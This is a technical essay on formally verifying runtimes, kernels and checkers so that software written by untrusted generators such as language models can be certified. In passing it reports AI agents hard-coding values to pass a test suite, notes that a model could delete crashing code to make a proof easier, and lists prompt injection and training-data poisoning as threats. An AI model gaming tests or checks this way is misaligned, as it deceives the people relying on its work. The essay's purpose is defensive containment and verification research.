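# Formal verification of execution layers for certifying machine-generated software

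## Certifying programs whose author cannot be trusted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. For decades engineers reserved it for a few critical components, because people had to write the proofs by hand, which cost far more than writing the code. Language models now write software faster than anyone can read it, and they have begun to write proofs as well. The question is whether anyone can certify such software without trusting the person or model that wrote it.

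One family of approaches verifies the execution layer, the software that stands between a program and the machine, such as a runtime, sandbox, operating-system kernel or interpreter. A proof that the layer admits only programs with a certain property, or always blocks certain operations, covers every program that runs through it. The author can then be an opaque generator, such as a language model, whose workings and intentions nobody can inspect or rely on.

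### Why testing is not enough

A generator may simply be careless. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic built in two weeks for under $20,000. It compiled a working Linux, but the agents had hard-coded values into it to satisfy the test suite.

Someone may also have tampered with the generator. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, name a compromised provider, a poisoned training set and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads) as possible sources of harmful code. They plan for a worst-case program, which may compute anything, misreport anything, and hide a forbidden operation in a branch that no test reaches.

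Testing is weak protection against a program whose author cannot be trusted, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, roughly 3 × 10³⁸. A billion tests a second for a hundred years would cover about one in 10²⁰ of them, and an attacker who has read the test suite needs only one input outside it. Human review can also miss flaws. As de Moura points out, Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, went undetected through two years of review, and that was one programmer's honest mistake. He still regards testing and proof as complementary, since tests find many bugs quickly and with little effort.

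### Specifications, proofs and the trusted base

A proof can cover all inputs at once, but someone must first write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. De Moura reports an experiment in which an AI agent translated the compression library zlib into the language Lean, then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original data. The proof covers every input smaller than one gibibyte at every compression level, which is more cases than any test suite could hold. It does not establish that the compressed file is any smaller than the original.

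Lean, which de Moura created, is a proof assistant, as are Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. People or machines write proofs in a proof assistant, and the software checks them. It is a large program with editors, libraries and automated search, but only a small part of it, the proof kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. De Moura says such a kernel is a few thousand lines long. Everything else, including the AI that searched for the proof, can be wrong without causing the kernel to accept a false theorem. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, he adds that users can export a Lean proof as data and run other checkers on it, two of which are themselves verified. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself; if two of them disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

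A checker, in general, is a program that accepts or rejects another program, or a proof about it. It is sound if whatever it accepts really satisfies the stated claim. Proving a checker sound still leaves a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, spell theirs out. Keel is a verified proof checker that runs inside the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, and no relation to a proof kernel). Its trusted base contains:

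- the component that formulates the claim
- the mathematical model of machine arithmetic
- the model of the C language
- the description of the kernel functions that Keel calls
- the printer that turns verified code into C text
- the C compiler

That is a fair amount to trust. The source of the proofs is not on the list.

Specifications come in two basic kinds, safety and liveness, and what an execution layer can enforce depends on which kind it is given. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a write outside the array. If a run violates a safety property, then it has some finite beginning after which every possible continuation also violates the property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually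 happens, such as the program finishing. Any finite beginning can still be continued into a run that satisfies a liveness property, because the good thing may happen later.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, total correctness combines "if the program stops, its answer is right" with "the program stops". Engineers often replace the liveness property with a deadline, because "finishes within one second" is a safety property that a clock can test. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach in the Linux kernel, where watchdog timers halt programs that run too long.

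### The two forms of guarantee

An admission check is a check that the layer makes once, before a program may run. The generator delivers a program *p* together with a certificate *c*, which is a proof or other evidence that a checker can test mechanically. Write *S* for the set of runs that the specification allows. The theorem behind the check then has this form:

> ∀*p* ∀*c*: accepts(*p*, *c*) ⇒ every run of *p* is in *S*

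Read aloud: for every program and every certificate, if the checker accepts the pair, then every run of the program satisfies the specification.

The run-time guarantee needs no certificate. Here *S* is a safety property, and *L* is the layer inside which the program runs:

> ∀*p*: every run of *p* inside *L* is in *S*

Read aloud: for every program, every run of that program inside the layer is safe.

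Neither formula includes a term for the program's author. The phrase "for every program" covers programs from a careful engineer, a sabotaged model or a random-number source, so the conclusion is equally strong whether or not we know anything about the author.

Researchers have proved theorems of both kinds. Cai and colleagues prove that Keel accepts a certificate only when the claim it supports is true, even if an attacker has complete control over the certificate and can supply a malformed one. For the run-time case, Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify a small framework through which an AI agent acts on the world. They represent the AI in the verification language Dafny as a procedure with no body. Dafny must then allow for any return value of the declared type, so the proof covers every action the AI could emit. The trusted base therefore excludes the model,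 its prompts, its training and its strategy.

Moon and Varshney's guarantee holds only if every effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface, a condition they call effect exclusivity. An effect is an operation that changes something outside the program, such as writing to disk or sending a packet. The theorem does not cover effects that bypass the interface through an operating system bug.

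The generator still affects how useful the system is. A poor one will submit programs that the checker keeps rejecting, and a hostile one may submit nothing, which violates no safety property. The formulas contain the specification, the checker and the layer, so a generator that can alter any of these regains its influence. De Moura therefore wants the verification layer to be separate from the AI that writes the code and not controlled by any single vendor.

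### One bad write, stopped twice

Suppose an array *a* has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and a program's only instruction stores 7 in *a*[12]. In a language without bounds checking, such as C, the write could overwrite whatever lies in memory beyond the array.

An admission check requires a proof that 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9 for each write to *a*[*i*]. The index here is 12, so the certificate would have to prove that 12 ≤ 9. That is false, so a sound checker rejects the certificate and the program never starts.

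With a run-time check, an interpreter starts the program without requiring evidence that it is safe. When it reaches the write, it evaluates the index, compares 12 with 9, and halts the program before any memory changes. The theorem about the interpreter is that it checks the index this way before every write in every program.

The admission check and the interpreter give different results when the index depends on the user. Suppose the program stores 7 in *a*[*i*] for whatever *i* the user types. The admission check rejects the program because the required claim fails for some *i*. The interpreter runs it and stops only if the user types an index out of range, such as 12 rather than 3. To gain admission, the generator can wrap the write in a test, "if 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9", so that the program itself checks the index at run time. The claim to prove is then that *i* lies between 0 and 9 whenever *i*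 lies between 0 and 9, which takes one step.

### Why a sound checker rejects harmless programs

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. This limits how well a checker can judge a program without a certificate, though doing without certificates would be more convenient.

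Let *q* be any program that never touches the array, and let *p* be the program that runs *q* and then writes to cell 12. This *p* is harmful exactly when *q* halts. A checker that always returned a correct verdict would therefore determine, for every *q*, whether it halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. So a checker that always returns a verdict must misjudge some programs. If it is sound, meaning that it never accepts a harmful program, all its mistakes are rejections of harmless ones.

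Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato give the modern version in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. Their verifier returns "true" or "don't know" for a claim, and it is sound if "true" is always right. A reasonable sound verifier can confirm every true claim about program behaviour only when the claims are trivial, meaning that they hold of all programs or of none. Any verifier that misses a true claim can be improved by hard-wiring that claim as a special case, but however many claims are added this way, it will still miss others. These results assume unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², far too many to enumerate.

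Linux lets administrators load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into the running kernel once an automatic checker, the eBPF verifier, has analysed them. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) gives five safe programs that the standard verifier rejects because each has an unsafe operation on a branch that can never run. An improved analysis detects these dead branches and accepts all five programs.

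A second example, from Cai and colleagues, resembles the ten-cell array. A program writes two blocks of data back to back into an 800-byte buffer. The first block takes *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte *u* and takes at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends by byte *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800 and the program is safe. But the verifier tracks the second block's start and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It adds them to get a range from 0 to 1600, and rejects the program.

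Jia and colleagues searched the change histories of popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made because the verifier rejected a safe program. One caching system that in principle needed two programs was split into seven. Rice's theorem explains only some of these rejections. The largest group, 27 changes, worked around limits on program size and complexity, and nine worked around bugs in the verifier.

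Certificates let the checker accept many harmless programs it would otherwise reject, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For the 800-byte buffer, a solver outside the kernel supplies a 33-step argument in which *u* and −*u* cancel, and the checker confirms each step. This approach is called proof-carrying code. For any sound checker, though, some harmless programs still have no certificate it would accept. Otherwise, one could decide whether *q* halts by running *q* while searching for a certificate for *p* and seeing which finishes first.

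A run-time monitor can enforce a policy without predicting whether a program will violate it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, gives the example of a policy that a program must never write to cells 0 to 511, which represent a disk's boot sector. No algorithm can decide in advance which programs obey this policy, but a monitor can enforce it because it intervenes just before a forbidden write happens.

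Monitoring a program as it runs usually slows it down, and the monitor may detect a violation so late that partly completed work has to be undone. There are also policies that no monitor can check. For example, a policy may require a program to behave exactly as it would if a secret file did not exist. To check this, a monitor would have to compare the actual run with one that never took place.

### Permission and correctness

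Designers of an execution layer must choose when to check a program. Hu and colleagues combine this choice with a second one, whether to check for permission or correctness, which gives four kinds of check. Suppose the specification calls for a 7 in cell 3 of an array, and the program writes it to cell 5. The write is within the array's bounds, so a permission check passes it. Only a correctness check, which compares the write with the specification, can catch the error.

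| | Permission: may the program do this? | Correctness: does the specification call for this? |
|---|---|---|
| At admission, once per program | Fixed allow lists; the eBPF verifier | Proof-carrying code; tests derived from a specification |
| At each effect, during the run | Sandboxes, such as gVisor and WebAssembly's system interface | A mediator that compares each effect with the specification |

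A mediator is a trusted component that alone can perform effects and that tests each proposed effect before performing it. Hu and colleagues propose one for device drivers that a language model repeatedly rewrites. They argue that a certificate covers only one version of a program, so each rewrite needs a new proof, while a mediator can keep testing effects against the same specification. They also argue that where effects are irreversible and the generator may be hostile, safety has to depend on the mediator, because a proof's guarantee fails without warning if one of its assumptions is false. Their position paper includes no implementation or measurements, and they grant that a system verified down to a trusted model of the machine would need no mediator.

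Correctness checks catch more problems than permission checks do, but they take more work to set up. A single rule about staying inside allotted memory can cover every program a sandbox runs, whereas checking correctness requires someone to write a correct specification for each task.

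## Checking a proof before the program runs

Operating systems sometimes let applications install small programs inside the kernel. The programs run fast there, but a faulty or hostile one could overwrite any part of the system. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that whoever supplies such a program should also supply a proof that it is safe. The kernel checks the proof once, then runs the program at full speed with no further checks. Later admission checks that rely on certificates build on this technique, called proof-carrying code.

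### From program to formula

The method has four steps:

1. The designer of the host (the system that will run the program) publishes a safety policy. It contains rules for turning a program into a logical formula, the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use, and a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it calls the program.
2. The producer, whom the host does not trust, runs a verification-condition generator on the program. This tool applies the policy's rules and outputs a formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
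3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the machine code.
4. The host runs the generator on the code it has received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. If it does, the host loads the code.

Because the host computes the formula itself, the producer cannot substitute a proof of something else. Altering the code in transit almost always changes the formula, so the original proof no longer matches it. If altered code still passes the check, it still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee point out that a digital signature gives a weaker guarantee, because it shows only where the code came from, and a supplier can sign an unsafe program.

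A policy can be more specific than a limit on which region of memory a program may use. In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and a program may write to its data word only if the tag is not zero. A seven-instruction program that adds one to the data word meets this policy by testing the tag first. The host took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof.

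### A loop worked through

Suppose a program writes 7 to every cell of the ten-cell array:

```
1   i := 0
2   invariant: i ≥ 0
3   if i ≥ 10, go to 7
4   a[i] := 7
5   i := i + 1
6   go to 2
7   stop
```

Line 2 is an annotation that states a loop invariant, a claim that holds every time the program reaches that point. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the code producer supplies an invariant for each loop.

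The generator works backwards from the end of the program. For each line it computes the condition that must hold just before that line runs:

| Line | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | true | Stopping is always safe |
| 6 | *i* ≥ 0 | The jump leads to the invariant, which must hold there |
| 5 | *i* + 1 ≥ 0 | Line 6's condition, with *i* + 1 in place of *i* |
| 4 | 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9 and *i* + 1 ≥ 0 | The write must stay inside the array, and line 5's condition must hold |
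| 3 | if *i* < 10, then 0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9 and *i* + 1 ≥ 0 | The program reaches line 4 only if *i* < 10 |
| 1 | 0 ≥ 0 | The invariant, with 0 in place of *i* |

The verification condition joins two claims. The invariant must hold when the program first reaches the loop, and whenever the invariant holds, line 3's condition must follow from it:

> 0 ≥ 0 ∧ ∀*i*: *i* ≥ 0 ⇒ (*i* < 10 ⇒ (0 ≤ *i* ≤ 9 ∧ *i* + 1 ≥ 0))

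In words, 0 is at least 0, and for every *i* that is at least 0 and below 10, *i* is a valid index and *i* + 1 is at least 0.

The proof is a short induction, so it covers every pass through the loop. Zero is at least 0. A whole number that is at least 0 and below 10 lies between 0 and 9, and adding one to it gives a positive number. For an array of ten billion cells, only the constants in the formula would change.

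The host does not have to trust the invariant. If the producer supplies a false one, such as *i* = 5, the formula requires 0 = 5 at the start of the loop, which nobody can prove. If the invariant is true but too weak, the host rejects a harmless program. With no information about *i*, for example, the formula would require every number below 10 to be a valid index, and −1 is not. If the producer changes line 3 so that the loop runs to cell 12, no invariant makes the formula provable, because the program writes outside the array.

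If the producer deletes line 5, the program writes to cell 0 forever, but its verification condition is still provable because the condition covers a safety property, and termination is a liveness property. A policy can guarantee termination with a cruder rule, such as forbidding all backward jumps.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that examine each arriving network packet and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. They wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha processor. A simple theorem prover found the proofs in 5 to 10 seconds, after they added some arithmetic facts it lacked.

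| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The certified filters were about ten times as fast as equivalent ones in the BSD Packet Filter, an interpreter that checks memory accesses as it runs. They were about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts run-time checks into machine code. The second figure better measures how much time the proofs saved, because both versions started from the same hand-tuned assembly code, while an interpreter is slow for other reasons too.

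Checking the proof takes time before the first packet arrives. For the TCP filter, faster execution made up for that time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, this takes roughly one second in the first case and half a minute in the second.

None of the four filters contains a loop. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine that uses a loop to compute the checksum of a packet header. It ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the kernel. Its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand.

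### What the host must trust

The host trusts the policy, the proof checker and the verification-condition generator, but not the producer or the proof. Necula and Lee's proof checker took about five pages of C. The generator can be much larger. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) puts the one built by Cedilla Systems at 23,000 lines. If a bug makes the generator produce the wrong formula, even a valid proof of that formula does not guarantee that the program satisfies the policy.

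Appel's version does without the generator. It defines the processor itself in logic. A machine state *s* consists of the contents of the registers and memory, and a step relation *s* ↦ *s*′ describes how each instruction turns one state into the next. The policy enters as a restriction on the steps. A load instruction, for instance, has a next state only if the policy permits reading that address. In this model a program that attempts a forbidden load gets stuck, and a program *p* is safe if it never can:

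> safe(*p*): ∀*s* ∀*s*′: (*p* is about to start in *s* and *s* ↦* *s*′) ⇒ ∃*s*″: *s*′ ↦ *s*″

Here ↦* stands for any number of steps, and the formula means that every state the program can reach has a next state. The model gets stuck at a forbidden load, while the real processor would carry it out. The proof establishes that the program never reaches such a load, so the processor and the model behave alike.

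The producer has to prove this statement from the axioms of logic and arithmetic. Other systems build rules into the generator, such as how an assignment changes a condition. Here, the producer proves those rules as lemmas and the host checks the proofs. The producer can also invent a new type system or style of argument, since the host doesn't impose one.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a proof-carrying system with a trusted base of fewer than 2,700 lines. SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java, had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and various Java virtual machines had between 50,000 and 200,000. To show why size matters, the paper cites a finding that early Java-enabled browsers had one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ would have about twelve security bugs and the new system about one, though a carefully written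 proof checker may well have fewer bugs per line than a browser.

Of the 2,700 lines, 1,865 are outside the checker and define the logic, the Sparc processor and the word "safe". A mistake in any of these definitions leads to a proof of the wrong theorem. Making the checker even smaller would therefore gain little.

Reducing the host's share of the work left the producer with more to do. By 2001 Appel's group had written about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs but still could not handle data structures that a program modifies in place. The paper that combined all the pieces appeared in 2010, according to the project's web page, Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*.

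### Why proofs are cheap to check and costly to find

A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule, so its work grows with the length of the proof. A prover has to search for those steps among many rules and endless possible intermediate claims, and no algorithm can decide for every formula of first-order logic whether a proof exists. Even for the small packet filters, finding a proof took over 2,000 times as long as checking it.

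Fast checking depends on short proofs. Necula and Lee warn that a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the program, mainly where many conditional branches follow one another, because each branch can double the number of paths. Adding invariants between the branches helps because the producer can then prove each piece of the program separately.

Loop invariants were the main obstacle. An invariant has to capture why a loop works. The one for the array loop is easy to guess, but Necula and Lee's tools could not find invariants for general assembly code. Necula doubted that proving finished programs would scale to realistic sizes. He thought it more promising for a compiler to construct the proof while it translates the program. A type-safe language already rules out bad memory accesses in the source code, and the compiler can use the same reasoning to prove that the machine code avoids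 them too.

A compiler of this kind can produce proofs without human help, but only of properties that the language's types express. Proving that a program performed its particular task correctly remained manual work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* reports that a proof for a 1,000-line compiler optimisation took 10,000 lines of Rocq and more than a person-year of expert effort, and describes such figures as typical. Few producers would put that much work into ordinary software when a sandbox could run it without a proof.

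### Certifying one answer at a time

A producer who cannot prove a program correct for all inputs may still be able to prove each of its answers correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that return a witness with every answer. A simple checker then uses the witness to confirm that the answer is correct.

Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and gives 4 and −5 as its witness. The checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side of that equation, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

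Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a failure in LEDA, their library of algorithms. LEDA included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a planar drawing of it. The published algorithm was correct, but the implementation had a bug that took them some days to find. They changed the program to give evidence for a "no" as well as a "yes". For a non-planar graph, it now identifies a part that cannot be drawn without crossings.

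The checker depends only on the task, so one checker can serve every program that performs it. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives a checker for sorting. Its witness records the input position of each output item, which lets the checker confirm in a single pass that the program has neither lost nor added any items. The checker itself has been proved correct in the proof assistant Ivy, so a language model could rewrite the sorting program repeatedly without anyone having to write a new proof.

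In return, the host has to check the output every time the program runs, and when a check fails, the user gets no answer. The witness also covers only the output, so a hostile program could sort a list correctly and delete a file along the way. The program therefore still needs a sandbox.

### The eBPF verifier: analysis without a certificate

Like Necula and Lee's checker, the Linux eBPF verifier determines whether a program may enter the kernel. It does not require a proof, so it has to reconstruct the safety argument from the program's code. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes how the verifier follows the program's paths, tracks approximately what each register and memory location may contain, and goes through loops repeatedly.

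Having the kernel's verifier analyze the program itself spares developers the work of writing proofs, and the kernel need not trust a compiler or any other outside tool. But the whole analysis becomes part of the trusted base. If one of its rules for updating a register's range is wrong, the verifier may record that an index lies between 0 and 9 when it is 12, and accept a program that writes outside its memory. Researchers have repeatedly found such soundness bugs, and an attacker who knows of one can write a program to exploit it.

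*Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that automatically checks for errors in how the verifier tracks register values. Agni translates the C code for this tracking into logical formulas, then tries to prove that the recorded ranges always include every value a register could hold. If the proof fails, it tries to build a small program that exposes the error. Its developers applied it to 16 kernel versions, starting with 4.14, and kernel developers have used it to repair faulty rules. Agni does not check the rest of the verifier.

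Other researchers have built replacements. PREVAIL, from 2019, also works without certificates, but it tracks relations between registers as well as each register's range. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) presents VeRefine, which infers certificates outside the kernel, so that only the certificate checker needs to be trusted. VeRefine outperformed PREVAIL on most of the paper's industrial benchmarks.

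Sun's *bpf*, a set of patches proposed for Linux in November 2025, keeps the existing verifier and adds proofs where its analysis is too coarse. When the verifier is about to reject a program, it identifies the claim that would let it continue and sends that claim to a solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a proof, and the kernel checks it.

One of Sun's examples shifts a signed 32-bit number right by 31 places, which leaves either 0 or −1, and then takes the bitwise AND of that value and −134. The result is either 0 or −134. The program has a branch that runs only if the result is −136, which is impossible. However, the verifier tracks which individual bits might be set, and every bit of −136 is possible on its own. It therefore follows the branch, finds an unsafe instruction there and rejects the program. The kernel accepted the program after the solver supplied a 715-step proof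 that the branch can never run.

With these patches, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The largest proofs reached 8.4 megabytes and took about three seconds to check. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver. The success rate may not hold for eBPF programs in general, because many of the 512 came from the same source code compiled with different settings. The patches also do not remove the verifier's soundness bugs, which matter as much as before because the verifier still makes most of the decisions.

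Moving the whole argument into a certificate would take the old analysis out of the trusted base. Fink's prototype does this for a subset of eBPF. A tool outside the kernel finds the loop invariants and pointer bounds, and a checker inside the kernel confirms them with a fixed set of rules, much as in the array example. Early experiments suggest that the prototype does particularly well on larger programs with complicated loops. In VEP, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, developers annotate their C programs, and a compiler carries the annotations into the eBPF code, where a small checker uses them. Both designs still need an exact safety policy. For Linux, that policy must cover every kernel function a program may call, and developers must revise it as the kernel changes.

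### Certificates for generated code

A language model that writes a program can also attempt the proof, which spares people the most laborious part of the method. *Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) presents an early prototype for code that handles files. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains '..'", and the system adds it as a precondition to every function that accesses the file system. The model writes its code in Dafny, which accepts a call to such a function only if it can prove that the precondition holds at that point. If verification fails, the system returns the error messages to the model, which has up to five attempts.

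In the one task tried, GPT-4 had to append a given file name to the path of a documents folder. When asked for Python, it joined the two strings, so a file name containing "../" could lead out of the folder to a sensitive file, a flaw known as a path traversal vulnerability. The Dafny version passed verification on the first attempt, using about 3,350 tokens and costing about 11 cents.

The result has several limitations. GPT-4 secured the property by adding preconditions to its own function, so the function is safe only if its caller never passes a name containing "..". If the caller is unverified code, something still has to test the name at run time. Kamran and colleagues translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand. They also had to make sure that the preconditions did not contradict one another, because a function whose preconditions can never be met satisfies any safety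 property. Dafny relies on an automatic solver instead of checking a finished proof, so the user has to trust far more than five pages of C. The study dates from 2024, and AI agents have since proved much larger results, including the one about zlib.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an AI system's answers in a framework called proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate, and an answer *y* to an input *x* complies if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. The AI returns its answer with a proof that the answer complies, and the user checks the proof with independent software. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the version of the checking software and the time. An auditor can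 later confirm what the user relied on and when, which a proof alone could not show.

Avni and colleagues present three case studies, which cover tax calculations, compliance by self-driving cars, and the transparency of recommendations. Like a certifying algorithm's witness, each proof covers a single answer. It takes the input as given, so if a taxpayer understates their income, the system can certify a tax bill that follows correctly from the false figure. Avni and colleagues exclude false inputs, mistaken rules and free-form prose from what the framework can certify.

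When a model keeps rewriting a program, proof-carrying code faces the objection from Hu and colleagues that each rewrite needs a new proof. Necula and Lee expected that reordering instructions or using different registers would typically leave the formula unchanged, and producers can reuse general lemmas across programs. A new algorithm, though, tends to need new invariants and a new proof. This hardly matters if proofs cost 11 cents a function, but it rules out frequent changes if a proof takes a person-year. The host must keep running the old version until the new proof arrives, even if the rewrite was meant to fix an urgent fault.

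## What language models have proved about real software

Proof-carrying code required producers to write proofs, which took too much work for most software. The small operating-system kernel seL4, for example, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026). In 2026, language models began to produce proofs about software of practical size.

These results differ in how much of the work the model did. In some projects, it proved claims about code that people had already written. In others, it also wrote the code, and sometimes the specification. In every project, a proof kernel or an automatic solver checks whether a claim has been proved, but no comparable tool can check whether a specification correctly describes what the software should do.

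### Proving code that already exists

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

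The project needed no handwritten specifications, because it used tests that already existed. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each library has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how the project turns a harness into a theorem:

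1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access, which might otherwise do silent damage.
2. A tool combines the program's machine code with Theorem's mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process. It outputs the claim that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the claim in Rocq, and Rocq's proof kernel checks it.
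4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new claim for the patched program, and Claude proves that instead.

For an input *b*, the theorem has this form:

> ∀*b*: *b* is smaller than 64 MB ⇒ every run of the program on *b* exits normally

"Every run" covers any memory layout and any response the modelled operating system could give. Exiting normally rules out memory errors, failed assertions and endless loops, so the theorem includes a liveness property as well as safety properties. Anyone can raise the 64 MB limit, but a theorem with a higher limit needs a new proof.

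Claude proved claims of this kind for 239 harnesses. The Rocq proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and a typical proof has about 600,000 lines. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026), so there are about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

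The work uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Others were security flaws, such as a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat.

A model that is allowed to patch a program can make the proof easier by deleting the code that crashes. To discourage this, the project penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and keeps a log of patches for auditors. Each theorem applies only to the final version of the program, so if Claude had to patch a library, the theorem does not cover the unpatched version that some users may still run.

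### What a proof about a test leaves out

A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed series of calls to the library, and the theorem covers only those calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. Because of a bug, the library compares the number of bytes requested with the length of the whole stream instead of the number of bytes left.

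The library compares the size of each read with the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes left. The proof succeeds because the harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and on the first read the whole stream is still left. But if another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the library copies all 40 because 40 is less than 64. Only 24 bytes remain, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. Reading in pieces is a normal way to use such a library, so the fault is in the library, not the calling program.

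The proofs for 32 of the libraries are public. For 29 of these, Lim and colleagues measured what share of the functions a library offers to other programs appear in its harness. The share averaged 22.1% and was below 10% for 15 of the 29. The harness for cJSON, a library of about 4,000 lines that handles the JSON data format, used 6.5% of these functions.

These percentages are only a rough guide to how much the proofs cover. One call to a parser can run a lot of a library's internal code, and parsers often handle untrusted data. But a harness that calls every function may do so in only one order.

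Some of the theorems establish more than the absence of crashes. For example, a harness may compress its input, decompress the result and fail if the output differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original data. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for the format.

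The proofs also cover a platform that few people use, RISC-V with a simple C library called musl. Anthropic notes that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with the standard C library, glibc. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the usual platform is harder to verify. Before a C program's own code starts, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The routine that compares two strings has 14 instructions in musl and 316 in the version of glibc that Leip's team had to verify.

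The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started on this problem in mid-September 2026, using language models guided by human experts. By the end of October they had a Lean proof about complete runs of an x86 program that includes glibc. It shows that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. The theorem assumes a particular processor model and an operating system on which memory requests never fail, and it allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up.

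AI agents have also helped to verify an execution layer. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, on RISC-V. Concurrent separation logic is a method for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. The project took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which tools generated about 331,000.

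The xv6 proof extends to programs that run on the kernel, including the command shell. Its theorems relate what a user may type to what the console must show. Anyone relying on the theorems has to review the definitions in their statements, but not those used only in the proofs. The developers used a Rocq command to list the definitions that the statements depend on, directly or indirectly.

### Writing the code and the proof together

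Existing code can be hard to prove correct because its programmers did not design it with a proof in mind. A model that writes both the code and the proof can choose a design that makes the proof easier. Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues used this approach in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) to build key-value databases that keep copies of their data on several machines.

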